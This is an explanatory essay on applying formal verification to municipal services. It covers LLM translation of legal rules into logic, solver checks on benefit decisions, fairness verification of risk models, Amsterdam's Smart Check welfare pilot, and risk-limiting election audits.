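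Each model produced a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. To compare two trees, the researchers first had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, match the conditions that express the same legal concept, which gave the trees a shared set of inputs. A solver then looked for a combination of inputs for which one tree gives yes and the other no. It removed every condition that made no difference, recorded the remaining pattern as an "edge case", and continued until its list covered all disagreements.

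Nine versions of each of ten provisions give 360 pairs, of which 304 remained after excluding those whose trees shared too few concepts for a useful comparison. About half of the remaining pairs disagreed on at least one case. Even in the quarter of pairs with the most shared structure, only 42% were logically equivalent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions differed from the others in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5's in 32%. A higher percentage means that a model's readings are more unusual, but an unusual reading may be the correct one.

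The most striking case concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as the geometry of a face, to infer a person's race. An exception mentions the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, and also the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Does the requirement of lawful acquisition extend to law enforcement too? Write F for labelling or filtering, Q for lawfully acquired data and L for law enforcement. In simplified form, the two readings of the exception are:

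- (F and Q) or L
- Q and (F or L)

If Q is true, both formulas reduce to "F or L". If Q is false, the first reduces to L and the second is false, so they disagree exactly when L is true and Q is false, whatever F is. A language model turned the solver's edge case into a story about a company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces. Four models' versions prohibit the system, and four others allow it. The ninth model's version did not contain the relevant choice.

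Lawyers also disagree about the same clause. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading. The even split therefore reflects a real ambiguity that a more capable model would not necessarily remove.

Other edge cases come from plain mistakes. EU law on unfair contract terms requires a business to prove that it negotiated a term individually with the customer. Kimi K2.5 turned this procedural rule into an extra condition that the customer has to meet. In a story about a gym that limits its liability for injuries, its version classifies the term as fair, while the versions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 classify it as unfair. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 also made the same second error in this provision, so comparing their two versions could not reveal it.

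The counts are imperfect because the models saw only the text of each article, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult, and nobody measured how often the matching step was correct. But people also translate the same law into different rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites an experiment in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act and produced different versions unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

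The city can use the same method on its own rules. Two teams that work separately will probably make some different mistakes, and a solver can list every case where their versions differ. The full list may be too long for a lawyer to read, since the number of edge cases in Vernie and Grabmair's pairs varied by a factor of a thousand or more. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the cases by cause and kept the simplest from each group, up to 25 per provision, for a total of 148. The city's lawyers could review a similar selection.

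### Who settles the disputed cases

The programmers and lawyers can correct a plain mistake themselves, but when the text allows two readings, someone with authority over it should decide. The council can amend its own articles. If the rule comes from national law, the responsible ministry can publish an interpretation, though a court may later overrule it. Bae explains, for example, that Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation issues dated interpretations, which the administration generally follows but which do not bind the courts. The city should therefore store the source and date of each reading next to the code, so it can find and reopen the affected cases if a court disagrees.

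Neither the supplier nor a vote among language models has that authority. Even an eight-to-one split over Article 5 would only have shown which reading is common among models.

Records of past decisions can help check a program's reading of the law, though they don't settle the law either. Bae wrote a program that determines whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, and compared it with 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies. One transitional clause, about companies that had qualified under older rules, can be read in two ways. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of those matched Bae's reading. Bae presents this as support for the reading, not as proof, since companies can misread the law too. The comparison is still better than a test written by the program's author, which the program can pass even if the author misread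 the law. A city could similarly test its rules module on old cases that an appeals body has decided.

A more political objection is that whoever writes the specification gains power over the people it governs. There is good evidence that programmers already have this power. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines French housing benefits, which the administration calculates with a program called CRISTAL. The researchers had no access to its source code, so they wrote their own version from the text of the law and interviewed the officials who draft that law. They identified three kinds of small choices that developers make without anyone noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. They also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of all the rules.

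The usual division of labour helps to explain this. Merigoux and colleagues report that lawyers in French agencies describe the rules in detail in ordinary language, and programmers turn the description into code, often without looking at the statute again. The description is often ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In each call, they may decide how the law applies to thousands of households without the public hearing of it.

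A written specification makes such choices visible, but it doesn't give more people the power to make them, and it could even concentrate that power. Once a "verified" version exists, officials may treat it as the law itself, and residents who read the law differently then have to argue against a machine-checked program. People inside government can also fight over who controls the code. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes how the French government folded Mes Aides, a benefits simulator launched in 2014, into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that if only the organisation that deploys an AI agent writes its rules, those rules may limit what the agent can reach but do not establish what authority it acts under.

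The objection is therefore more a reason to control how people write specifications than to avoid writing them. For each rule, the city could publish the article it translates, the interpretation chosen, the interpretations rejected, and the office that decided. It could invite welfare advisers to submit difficult cases before the system is used. Most importantly, whoever hears appeals must be free to depart from the code, because the code may misstate the law or accurately implement a rule that is unlawful.

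*Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 Galois essay by Mike Dodds, says that a useful specification has, among other things, broad agreement among designers and users, and stability under change. Benefit rules often lack both. Dodds argues that most software has no precise and coherent specification, and that the famous successes of verification come from the few kinds of system that suit it. The part of the assistant that calculates a benefit is more like those systems than the rest of it is, but only where the law leaves little to judgement.

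Some terms in the rules should be left for people to interpret. Heydari and Leowald use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's well-known example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but reasonable people can disagree about bicycles or toy cars. Lawyers call terms like "vehicle" open-textured. Heydari and Leowald propose full proofs for calculations and deadlines, but for open-textured questions they propose checking only that the argument covers every required step. If the city excuses residents who miss an interview for "good cause", a program can check that a caseworker considered illness and childcare and recorded a reason, but not whether the reason was good enough.

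*Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies a rule of Dutch insolvency law using both hand-written code and a language model. The code, written in Catala, sets out the rule's structure, while the model supplies the inputs and resolves the open-textured terms by comparison with earlier cases. The structure of the decision stays fixed and readable, but the result can still depend on the model's judgement. When benefits might be refused, it seems safer for a caseworker to make that judgement.

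### Checking the reasons in each decision letter

Once the rules are written in logic, the city can also use them for run-time checks, which test each output before it takes effect. A run-time check doesn't need a proof about the part that produced the output. For example, the city could let a language model draft the letter explaining a refusal, then have a solver test the stated reason against the rules before the letter goes out.

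Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built such a check for CalFresh, but applied it to past decisions, not a live service. They took 50 cases from the state's public register of appeal decisions, ten for each of five subjects: income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They extracted the agency's stated reason, its decision and the facts of the case from each record.

Then, to encode the law, the researchers used a program to split the state's eligibility manual into separate provisions and pick out the key terms, such as "gross income" and "household size". OpenAI's o1 model translated each provision into a logical rule, which the researchers stored with its citation. The model also translated the agency's reason into the same vocabulary so that the solver could compare it with the rules.

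SAT (satisfiable) means that the stated reason is consistent with the rules, the facts and the decision. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that it is not, though the decision may still be right. Suppose a letter refuses an applicant because her income of $1,900 exceeds the city's limit of $2,000. The reason is false, but the refusal may still be correct if she lives outside the city. The city should hold the letter while a caseworker checks whether the decision is wrong or only the reason. The reason matters even when the decision is right, because an applicant who is given a false one cannot tell what to contest.

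To test the check, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran each case twice, once with its original decision and once with the decision reversed but the reason unchanged. They counted SAT as correct for the original and UNSAT as correct for the reversed version.

| Subject | Correct SAT and UNSAT answers | Score for naming the provision (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |
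| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |

The F1 score, which is 1 at best, combines how often the solver named the expected provision with how few others it named. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the expected provision consistently appeared in the answer. If so, a score of 0.51 for income means that the solver typically named about three provisions when only one was expected. That is still a short list for a reviewer to read, but the solver may return a different list for the same conflict because several small sets of provisions can explain it.

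The accuracy figures are a limited guide to how the check would perform on real letters, because the researchers created every error themselves, by attaching a reason for refusal to an approval or a reason for approval to a refusal. Few agencies would send a letter that contradicts itself so plainly. Real mistakes are more likely to involve an outdated limit, a miscounted household or a forgotten exception, and the study does not measure how many of those the check would catch. The tests also focused on decisions that depend on a single provision.

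If a formal rule leaves out a legal exception, a checker could approve a wrong decision. California's gross income test does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member, but the income rule that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla print mentions only income, household size and the limit. A checker using that rule would accept a letter that refuses a disabled applicant because of her gross income. Adding the exemption as a separate rule would not help, because in ordinary logic a new rule never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. The exemption has to go into the condition of the income rule, or the rules have to be written in a language with built-in support for exceptions, such as Catala.

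The same record contains two income limits for a single person, $1,354 under the standard rule and $2,082 for people who qualify under a broader category. The applicant's income of $2,678.41 exceeded both, so it didn't matter which one applied. It would matter for someone with an income of $1,800, which falls between the two limits. The printed rule can't be used to determine which limit applies, because its limit depends only on household size.

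### Why the rules should stay outside the language model

The city might wonder why it needs a rules module at all, when a language model can read the articles and apply them. A rule with nested exceptions is a good test of that idea. Suppose a resident must have lived in the city for six months, unless she is a refugee, unless she already receives a resettlement payment. In logic, she meets the condition if

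six months or (refugee and not payment).

A refugee who arrived two months ago and receives no payment meets the condition. A careless reader might stop reading at the six-month requirement and refuse her.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules of this shape. The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing a solver-based eligibility system, so they have an interest in the result. Their 225 scenarios cover two requirements of British immigration law and two invented sets of rules, one for certifying spacecraft crew and equipment and one for construction insurance. On a simpler immigration requirement with several alternative routes, the leading models got all 43 scenarios right. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right on the spacecraft rules. The researchers ran each of the seven failures ten more times, and all 70 answers were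 wrong, so repeating the question and taking the most common answer would not have helped.

All seven errors were refusals of applicants who qualified. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

By April 2026, most of the failures had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on about 1.5% of the spacecraft scenarios, although its name was the same and no new version had been announced. GPT-5.4 had likewise improved from 96.6% to 100% on the insurance rules. On another 20 difficult insurance scenarios, GPT-5.4 matched the solver's perfect score, while three other model configurations each missed the same one. Stronger models released since then may well get every scenario right.

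So the study is weak evidence that language models can't apply nested exceptions, and better evidence that their accuracy can change without notice. Here the change was an improvement, but a city that had tested the model in March would have had an out-of-date result by April. There is also reason for some caution about the solver's perfect score, because Simpson and colleagues measured it against rules they had encoded themselves. They also report that their system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from an existing outside set of legal tests.

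With a separate rules module, the city can read the rule it applies, prove properties of it, and know that it stays the same until someone changes it. These benefits hold even if language models are good at logic. A language model can still draft the code from the articles. People can then review that one draft before it goes into service, which is far more practical than reviewing 100,000 applications of the rule.

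### Correct rules, wrong facts

Even a fully verified rules module depends on the facts it receives. If the language model extracts the facts correctly for 97% of the city's 100,000 applications a year, the module will correctly apply the rules to wrong facts in the other 3,000.

To get 97% of applications entirely right, the model must get each fact right 99.7% of the time, assuming each application contains ten facts and errors are independent (0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). At 99% for each fact, only about 90% of applications would be entirely correct, and some 9,600 in every 100,000 would contain an error. A supplier who quotes an accuracy figure should state whether it applies to individual facts or whole applications.

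A wrong fact does not always lead to a wrong decision. If a resident earns $1,200 and the model records $2,100, she loses her benefit. If it records $1,250, she is still below the income limit, though the amount of her benefit may change.

The most direct remedy is to show residents the extracted facts and ask them to confirm or correct them. If they caught two thirds of the errors, 1,000 faulty cases would remain. But some people press "confirm" without reading, and others misunderstand the question. The applicant in the CalFresh case earned $728.11 a month from his job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. He testified that someone had told him the unemployment benefit did not count. If he had seen a screen listing his income as $728.11, he might have confirmed it in good faith, and even a correct rule would then have placed him below the limit. It is better to ask residents about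 things they know, such as each payment they received last month, and use the rules module to determine which payments count as income.

Official records avoid that misunderstanding, but they can be out of date. In the CalFresh case, the county learned of the unemployment benefit from a payment verification report that came more than six weeks after the first payment. According to the French research institute IPP, France has calculated many benefits from income two years earlier, although the authorities receive monthly updates on earnings. A reform of housing benefit in January 2021 was a step towards using current income. More current records would reduce the errors, but they would still not include unreported cash work or a sister who moved in last week.

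The city could also have a second model extract the facts and compare the results. This catches errors where the two models disagree, but misses errors they share. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, all eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human coders on 16% of the questions.

Caseworkers can check the facts too, but they cannot recheck every application. For each application, a solver can use the encoded rules to test whether any plausible error, such as two swapped digits or one missing household member, would change the decision. Caseworkers then need to check only the facts that could affect the result.

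| Remedy | Errors it can catch | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Residents confirm the facts | Misread messages | Questions that residents misunderstand or don't read |
| Official records | Forgotten or misstated payments | Recent changes and unreported income |
| A second model extracts the facts | Readings on which the models differ | Mistakes that both models make |
| Caseworkers check the facts that would change the decision | Errors that matter most to the resident | Kinds of error that nobody thought to list |

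These remedies work best together because they miss different errors. The city could take income from official records where they are recent, ask residents to confirm those amounts and who lives in their household, and send a case to a caseworker when the two sources disagree or a small error would reverse the decision. Before the city sends a refusal letter, a phone call to the resident may help more than a second model, since she can mention facts missing from both the records and her messages.

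## What can be proved about fairness between groups

The facts of each case also go to the risk model, which ranks applications for review. A review can delay a payment and lead to questions about a family's private life, even if they have done nothing wrong. The city wants to know whether the model puts this burden on some groups more than others. A supplier may offer to prove that it doesn't, but the value of that proof depends on how the supplier defines fairness.

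### Three definitions

Suppose the city flags an application for review when its risk score exceeds a cutoff, and suppose it also knows which applications really contain an error. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with an error | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, without an error | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with an error | 40 | 80 |
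| Not flagged, without an error | 860 | 720 |

The **false-positive rate** is the share of error-free applications that the model flags:

flagged without an error ÷ all without an error.

Among residents who filled in their forms correctly, 80 of 800 in group B (10%) face a review, more than twice the rate in group A, where 40 of 900 do (4.4%).

**Precision** is the share of flagged applications that really contain an error:

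flagged with an error ÷ all flagged.

The model's flags are correct for 60 of the 100 applicants it flags in group A and 120 of the 200 it flags in group B, or 60% in each. By this measure the model treats the groups equally, because a flag is equally reliable in both.

**Individual fairness** compares single applicants and involves no rates. Write f(x, a) for the score of an applicant with a protected attribute a, such as ethnicity or sex, and other facts x. The property is

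f(x, a) = f(x, a′), for every x, a and a′.

In words, changing only the protected attribute leaves the score unchanged. Researchers use several names for this property. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) calls it counterfactual fairness, while *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls it dependency fairness. Other researchers use "individual fairness" for the wider requirement that similar people get similar results. The city should therefore ask a supplier for the formula as well as the name.

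### Why the rates cannot all be equal

For both groups, the model in the table misses 40% of the errors and has a precision of 60%. Its false-positive rates differ only because 10% of group A's applications contain an error, compared with 20% of group B's.

To see why, let p be the share of applications with an error, m the share of those errors that the model misses, and v its precision. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of all applicants. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of applicants without an error, 1 − p, gives

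false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose the same share of a model's flags are correct in two groups, and the model misses the same share of true cases in each. If true cases are more common in one group, the groups' false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related one for risk scores in the same year.

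The city could require a false-positive rate of 4.4% in both groups, but precision or the miss rate would then have to differ between them. If precision stayed at 60%, the model would have to miss 73% of the errors in group B, compared with 40% in group A. If the miss rate stayed at 40%, precision in group B would have to rise to 77%, so 23% of flags in group B would be wrong, compared with 40% in group A.

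The result concerns exact equality, so the gaps may be small when the groups have similar error rates. It also depends on the rates of 10% and 20% being correct. If caseworkers have judged group B's mistakes more harshly in the past, the recorded rates may differ even if the real ones are the same.

A verifier could prove both that the model in the table has equal precision across groups and that its false-positive rates are unequal. A proof can't determine which measure of fairness to use, so the council has to decide whether it matters more that people who made no mistake face the same risk of review in each group, or that a flag is equally reliable in each group.

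### Proving individual fairness with two copies of the network

To verify individual fairness, a tool gives two copies of the network the same facts x but different values of the protected attribute. It then searches for an x at which the outputs differ.

A model with a single neuron might compute the score ReLU(x + a − 1), where x is between 0 and 1, and a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. Two applicants with x = 0.8 who differ only in their group score 0.8 and 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 flags one and not the other. If a verification tool proves that a model has no such pair, then changing only the group never changes the decision for any possible applicant, and the tool needs no information about who actually applies to prove this.

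*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats this as ordinary neural network verification, so techniques such as branch and bound apply, although the two copies together contain twice as many neurons as one. The city should ask for a proof about scores as well as flags, because a change too small to cross the cutoff can still move an application up the queue.

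The tools have improved quickly. According to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), DeepGemini translates the problem into SMT formulas but can handle only problems of limited size. Fairify is more efficient because it splits the problem into parts and removes neurons. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a tool that computes bounds, refines them where they are too loose, and reports what percentage of possible inputs it has proved fair or unfair. Many possible inputs never occur in practice, so this is not a percentage of applicants. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead aims to guarantee individual fairness through how a network is trained.

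NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 verification competition, now includes a fairness tool called FairNNV. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on inputs from Adult Census, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. They report that it certified 87% to 89% of these inputs as fair, in under a second each. Some of the remaining inputs may be undecided rather than unfair.

### When postcode stands in for ethnicity

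A supplier can satisfy individual fairness just by removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs. The proof is then trivial, because the score can't depend on something the model never receives. Boetius and colleagues consider the definition inadequate for this reason, and note that withholding the attribute can be harmful.

Suppose the city's risk model doesn't receive ethnicity but does receive postcode. Among error-free applications, it flags 5% of those from the north of the city and 20% of those from the south, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. If 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in the south, the false-positive rates are:

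- Group A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%
- Group B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

The proof of individual fairness is still correct, but members of group B who made no mistake are about twice as likely to face a review. Postcode is acting as a proxy, meaning it partly reveals a protected attribute.

Removing postcode may not solve the problem. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) observe in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* that models often reconstruct a sensitive attribute from the remaining facts. One Dutch municipality's risk model for re-examining benefit recipients did not use nationality, age or health. Officials investigated whether other information in the model, such as language skills, was related to nationality or origin. They could not rule this out and stopped developing an improved version, according to *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry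 in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms.

Individual fairness roughly matches a ban on direct discrimination. The Dutch research report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) defines direct discrimination as treating people differently because of a protected characteristic without an objective justification. A rule based on postcode can disadvantage a group without meeting that definition.

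Some facts correlated with ethnicity may still be reasonable to use. An applicant with three irregular jobs has more chances to misreport her income, and such jobs may be more common in one group. Bastani and colleagues include a definition called path-specific causal fairness, which lets a protected attribute influence the result only through facts that someone has judged relevant, such as a college degree in hiring. A verifier can check that condition, but people have to decide whether irregular work is relevant or an excuse to discriminate.

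### Group measures need a model of the population

A false-positive rate depends on how often each kind of applicant occurs, which can't be determined from the network's weights. The verifier therefore also needs a population model, which assigns a probability to each combination of facts about an applicant, for each group. This model is part of the environment model E, so the proof holds only if the population model is accurate.

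Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, introduced FairSquare, the first verifier for such properties. It divides the possible inputs into regions and adds up the probability of those where it knows the decision. Suppose a similar tool has sorted the error-free applications in the city's two groups as follows:

| | Always flagged | Never flagged | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
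| Group A | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Group B | 8% | 88% | 4% |

The false-positive rate is between 4% and 10% for group A and between 8% and 12% for group B. If the city requires group A's rate to be at least 80% of group B's, these bounds don't show whether the model complies, because the ratio could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.25. The tool then splits the undecided input regions into smaller ones and recalculates the bounds. Once it has narrowed them to 5–6% for group A and 10–11% for group B, the ratio is at most 0.6, which proves that the model fails the requirement.

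Albarghouthi and colleagues analysed a hiring program that considers only an applicant's college ranking and years of experience. In their population model, members of a minority tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. Although the program does not use ethnicity, their tool FairSquare proved that the program hires minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for other applicants. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio of the two hiring rates was above 90%.

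The FairSquare evaluation covered 39 combinations of a decision program and a population model, with a limit of 15 minutes for each main calculation. FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair, and could not decide the other seven. Several of the programs never read an applicant's sex. FairSquare proved them fair under a population model that treated all facts about applicants as unrelated, but unfair under models that included correlations from real data. A supplier who chooses the population model can therefore influence the result.

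FairSquare was slow, and the largest network in its tests had only 37 parameters. Bastani and colleagues built VeriFair, which uses random sampling instead of exact calculation. They tested it on a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. The fairness requirement was that the network recognise sketches drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as those drawn inside it. The true ratio was about 59%. VeriFair took 28,000 samples and about ten minutes to reach an answer with at most a one in ten billion chance of error. When the researchers set the requirement almost exactly at the true ratio, VeriFair had not finished after 96 hours.

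That tiny chance of error accounts only for unlucky samples. The sketches came from two other neural networks trained to imitate people's drawings, and VeriFair's guarantee doesn't cover the difference between those imitations and real drawings.

Boetius and colleagues returned to proofs that hold with certainty. Their tool, PV, took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare couldn't solve in 15 minutes. It also took an average of 21 seconds to analyse the probability of wrong outputs from the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. But the new fairness benchmark they designed to test PV's limits has only one to eight inputs. The city's risk model uses a few dozen, so the city should ask for evidence that a tool can handle that many before requiring such a proof in a contract. FairNNV doesn't yet verify group fairness, which its developers have left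 to future work.

Verifying false-positive rates also requires the population model to include the probability that an application with given facts contains an error. FairSquare's tests used a recorded fact, such as being at least 18, to decide whether an applicant counted as qualified. But nobody knows whether an application contains an error if no caseworker has examined it. The city would have to review a random sample of applications, regardless of their scores, to estimate that probability.

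*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes that a government agency publish an official population model, perhaps based on census data, and that organisations be required to check their programs against it. This would stop suppliers from choosing a model that makes their programs look fair. However, a census doesn't record mistakes on benefit forms, so the agency would need other data for false-positive rates.

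### A changed population voids the guarantee

Suppose groups A and B were more evenly spread across the city when the supplier did its proof, and rising rents then changed where people live. The risk model still flags 5% of error-free applications from the north and 20% from the south.

| | At the time of the proof | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A living in the south | 40% | 20% |
| Group B living in the south | 50% | 80% |
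| Group A's false-positive rate | 11% | 8% |
| Group B's false-positive rate | 12.5% | 17% |
| Group A's rate as a share of group B's | 88% | 47% |

The supplier correctly proved that the ratio was above 80%. The model hasn't changed since, but the mix of applicants has, so the proof no longer applies to the city's applicants. The city's own decisions can also change who applies. A proof of individual fairness doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible applicant, regardless of how many there are of each kind.

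A supplier can make the guarantee last longer by proving it for a range of populations. If between 40% and 55% of each group lives in the south, the lower group's flagging rate is always at least 83% of the higher group's, as long as the rates inside and outside the south stay the same. The city could then check once a year whether its applicants are still within that range. The supplier could also use Shifty, a training method mentioned in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that offers high-confidence guarantees when the mix of groups changes. Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real people as they arrive, though an unfair model might be in use for some time before the tool detects it.

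### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced many of these problems when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Design began in 2019, the year a scandal over childcare benefits became public. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud with the help of an algorithm. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

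The city tested the model's fairness statistically and shared code and test results with journalists, so the results are unusually well documented. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which includes interviews with those involved. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals.

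Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that is fairly easy to interpret. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including past benefits, assets and the number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision, according to the city's own description of the system, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

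The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The labels were also partly subjective, so any bias in past investigations could have passed into the model.

Because Smart Check didn't receive nationality, a proof of individual fairness for that attribute would have been trivial. The measured results for the original model were far from equal:

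| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose the measure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. By the false-positive rate, the gap was about 70%. By precision, the model did worse for Dutch applicants, because those it flagged were more likely to have done nothing wrong. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities was larger, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

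### The reweighting and the pilot

The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

In the two groups of 1,000 from the start of this section, for example, counting each error in group A as 1.5 errors and each in group B as 0.75 gives both groups 150 errors. Weighting error-free applications by 0.944 in group A and 1.0625 in group B gives both groups 850 of those. In the weighted data, a person's group no longer predicts errors, so the model is less likely to learn proxies for group membership.

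In Amsterdam, the method made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged almost equal on the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off between measures mathematically guaranteed, which somewhat overstates the theorem. The theorem shows that the measures can't all be equal when the true rates differ between groups, but it doesn't show that narrowing one gap must always widen another.

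In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, whereas the original model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

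Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cutoff that was too low for real applicants, since far fewer of them had errors than in the training data. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or the result may partly reflect chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, where the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group. This suggests that the pilot's 1,600 applications were too few to show whether the reversal was real or due to chance.

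A formal proof would probably not have prevented the failure. Even if the city had proved that the reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares for the population in its test data, the pilot could still have failed as it did.

### Why the city stopped, and what people concluded

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

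Several people who worked on Smart Check thought the city had given up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating, but wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, told the journalists that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

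The critics objected to the project itself. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

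Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. The arithmetic supports him, since ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups and a pilot with 1,600 applicants would average fewer than two people in each. A verifier could in principle check all 1,024 groups, but only with enough data to model the population of each.

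The pilot shows that this model failed, but it doesn't prove de Zwart's conclusion that no such system could be fair. The caseworkers' bias also remains uncorrected, as Berkers observed. De Zwart proposed that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Its error rates might also differ between groups, but a person it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

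## Votes, citizens' assemblies and online deliberation

The benefits assistant is meant to leave fewer eligible families without help, but no proof about its code can show whether it does. Elections are different because the law defines the winner as whoever gets the most valid votes, so a guarantee about the count is also a guarantee about the outcome. Formal procedures can also select the members of a citizens' assembly or choose statements that represent what thousands of people wrote online, though guarantees about these procedures cover less of what people care about.

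### Checking an election without trusting the software

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack proposed a standard for voting systems called software independence. A system meets it if an undetected fault in the software, whether a bug or an attack, cannot change the result without leaving evidence of the change. A machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails, because a fault could corrupt every record of what voters chose. A scanner that counts paper ballots can pass without a proof that its code is correct, because people can compare its totals with the paper.

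A risk-limiting audit can make that comparison without counting every ballot. Auditors draw ballots at random, read them by hand, and continue until they have strong evidence for the reported result or have counted all the ballots. The risk limit is the highest chance that they stop early when the reported winner lost. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* that such audits can correct a wrong result whatever caused it, including hacking and human error.

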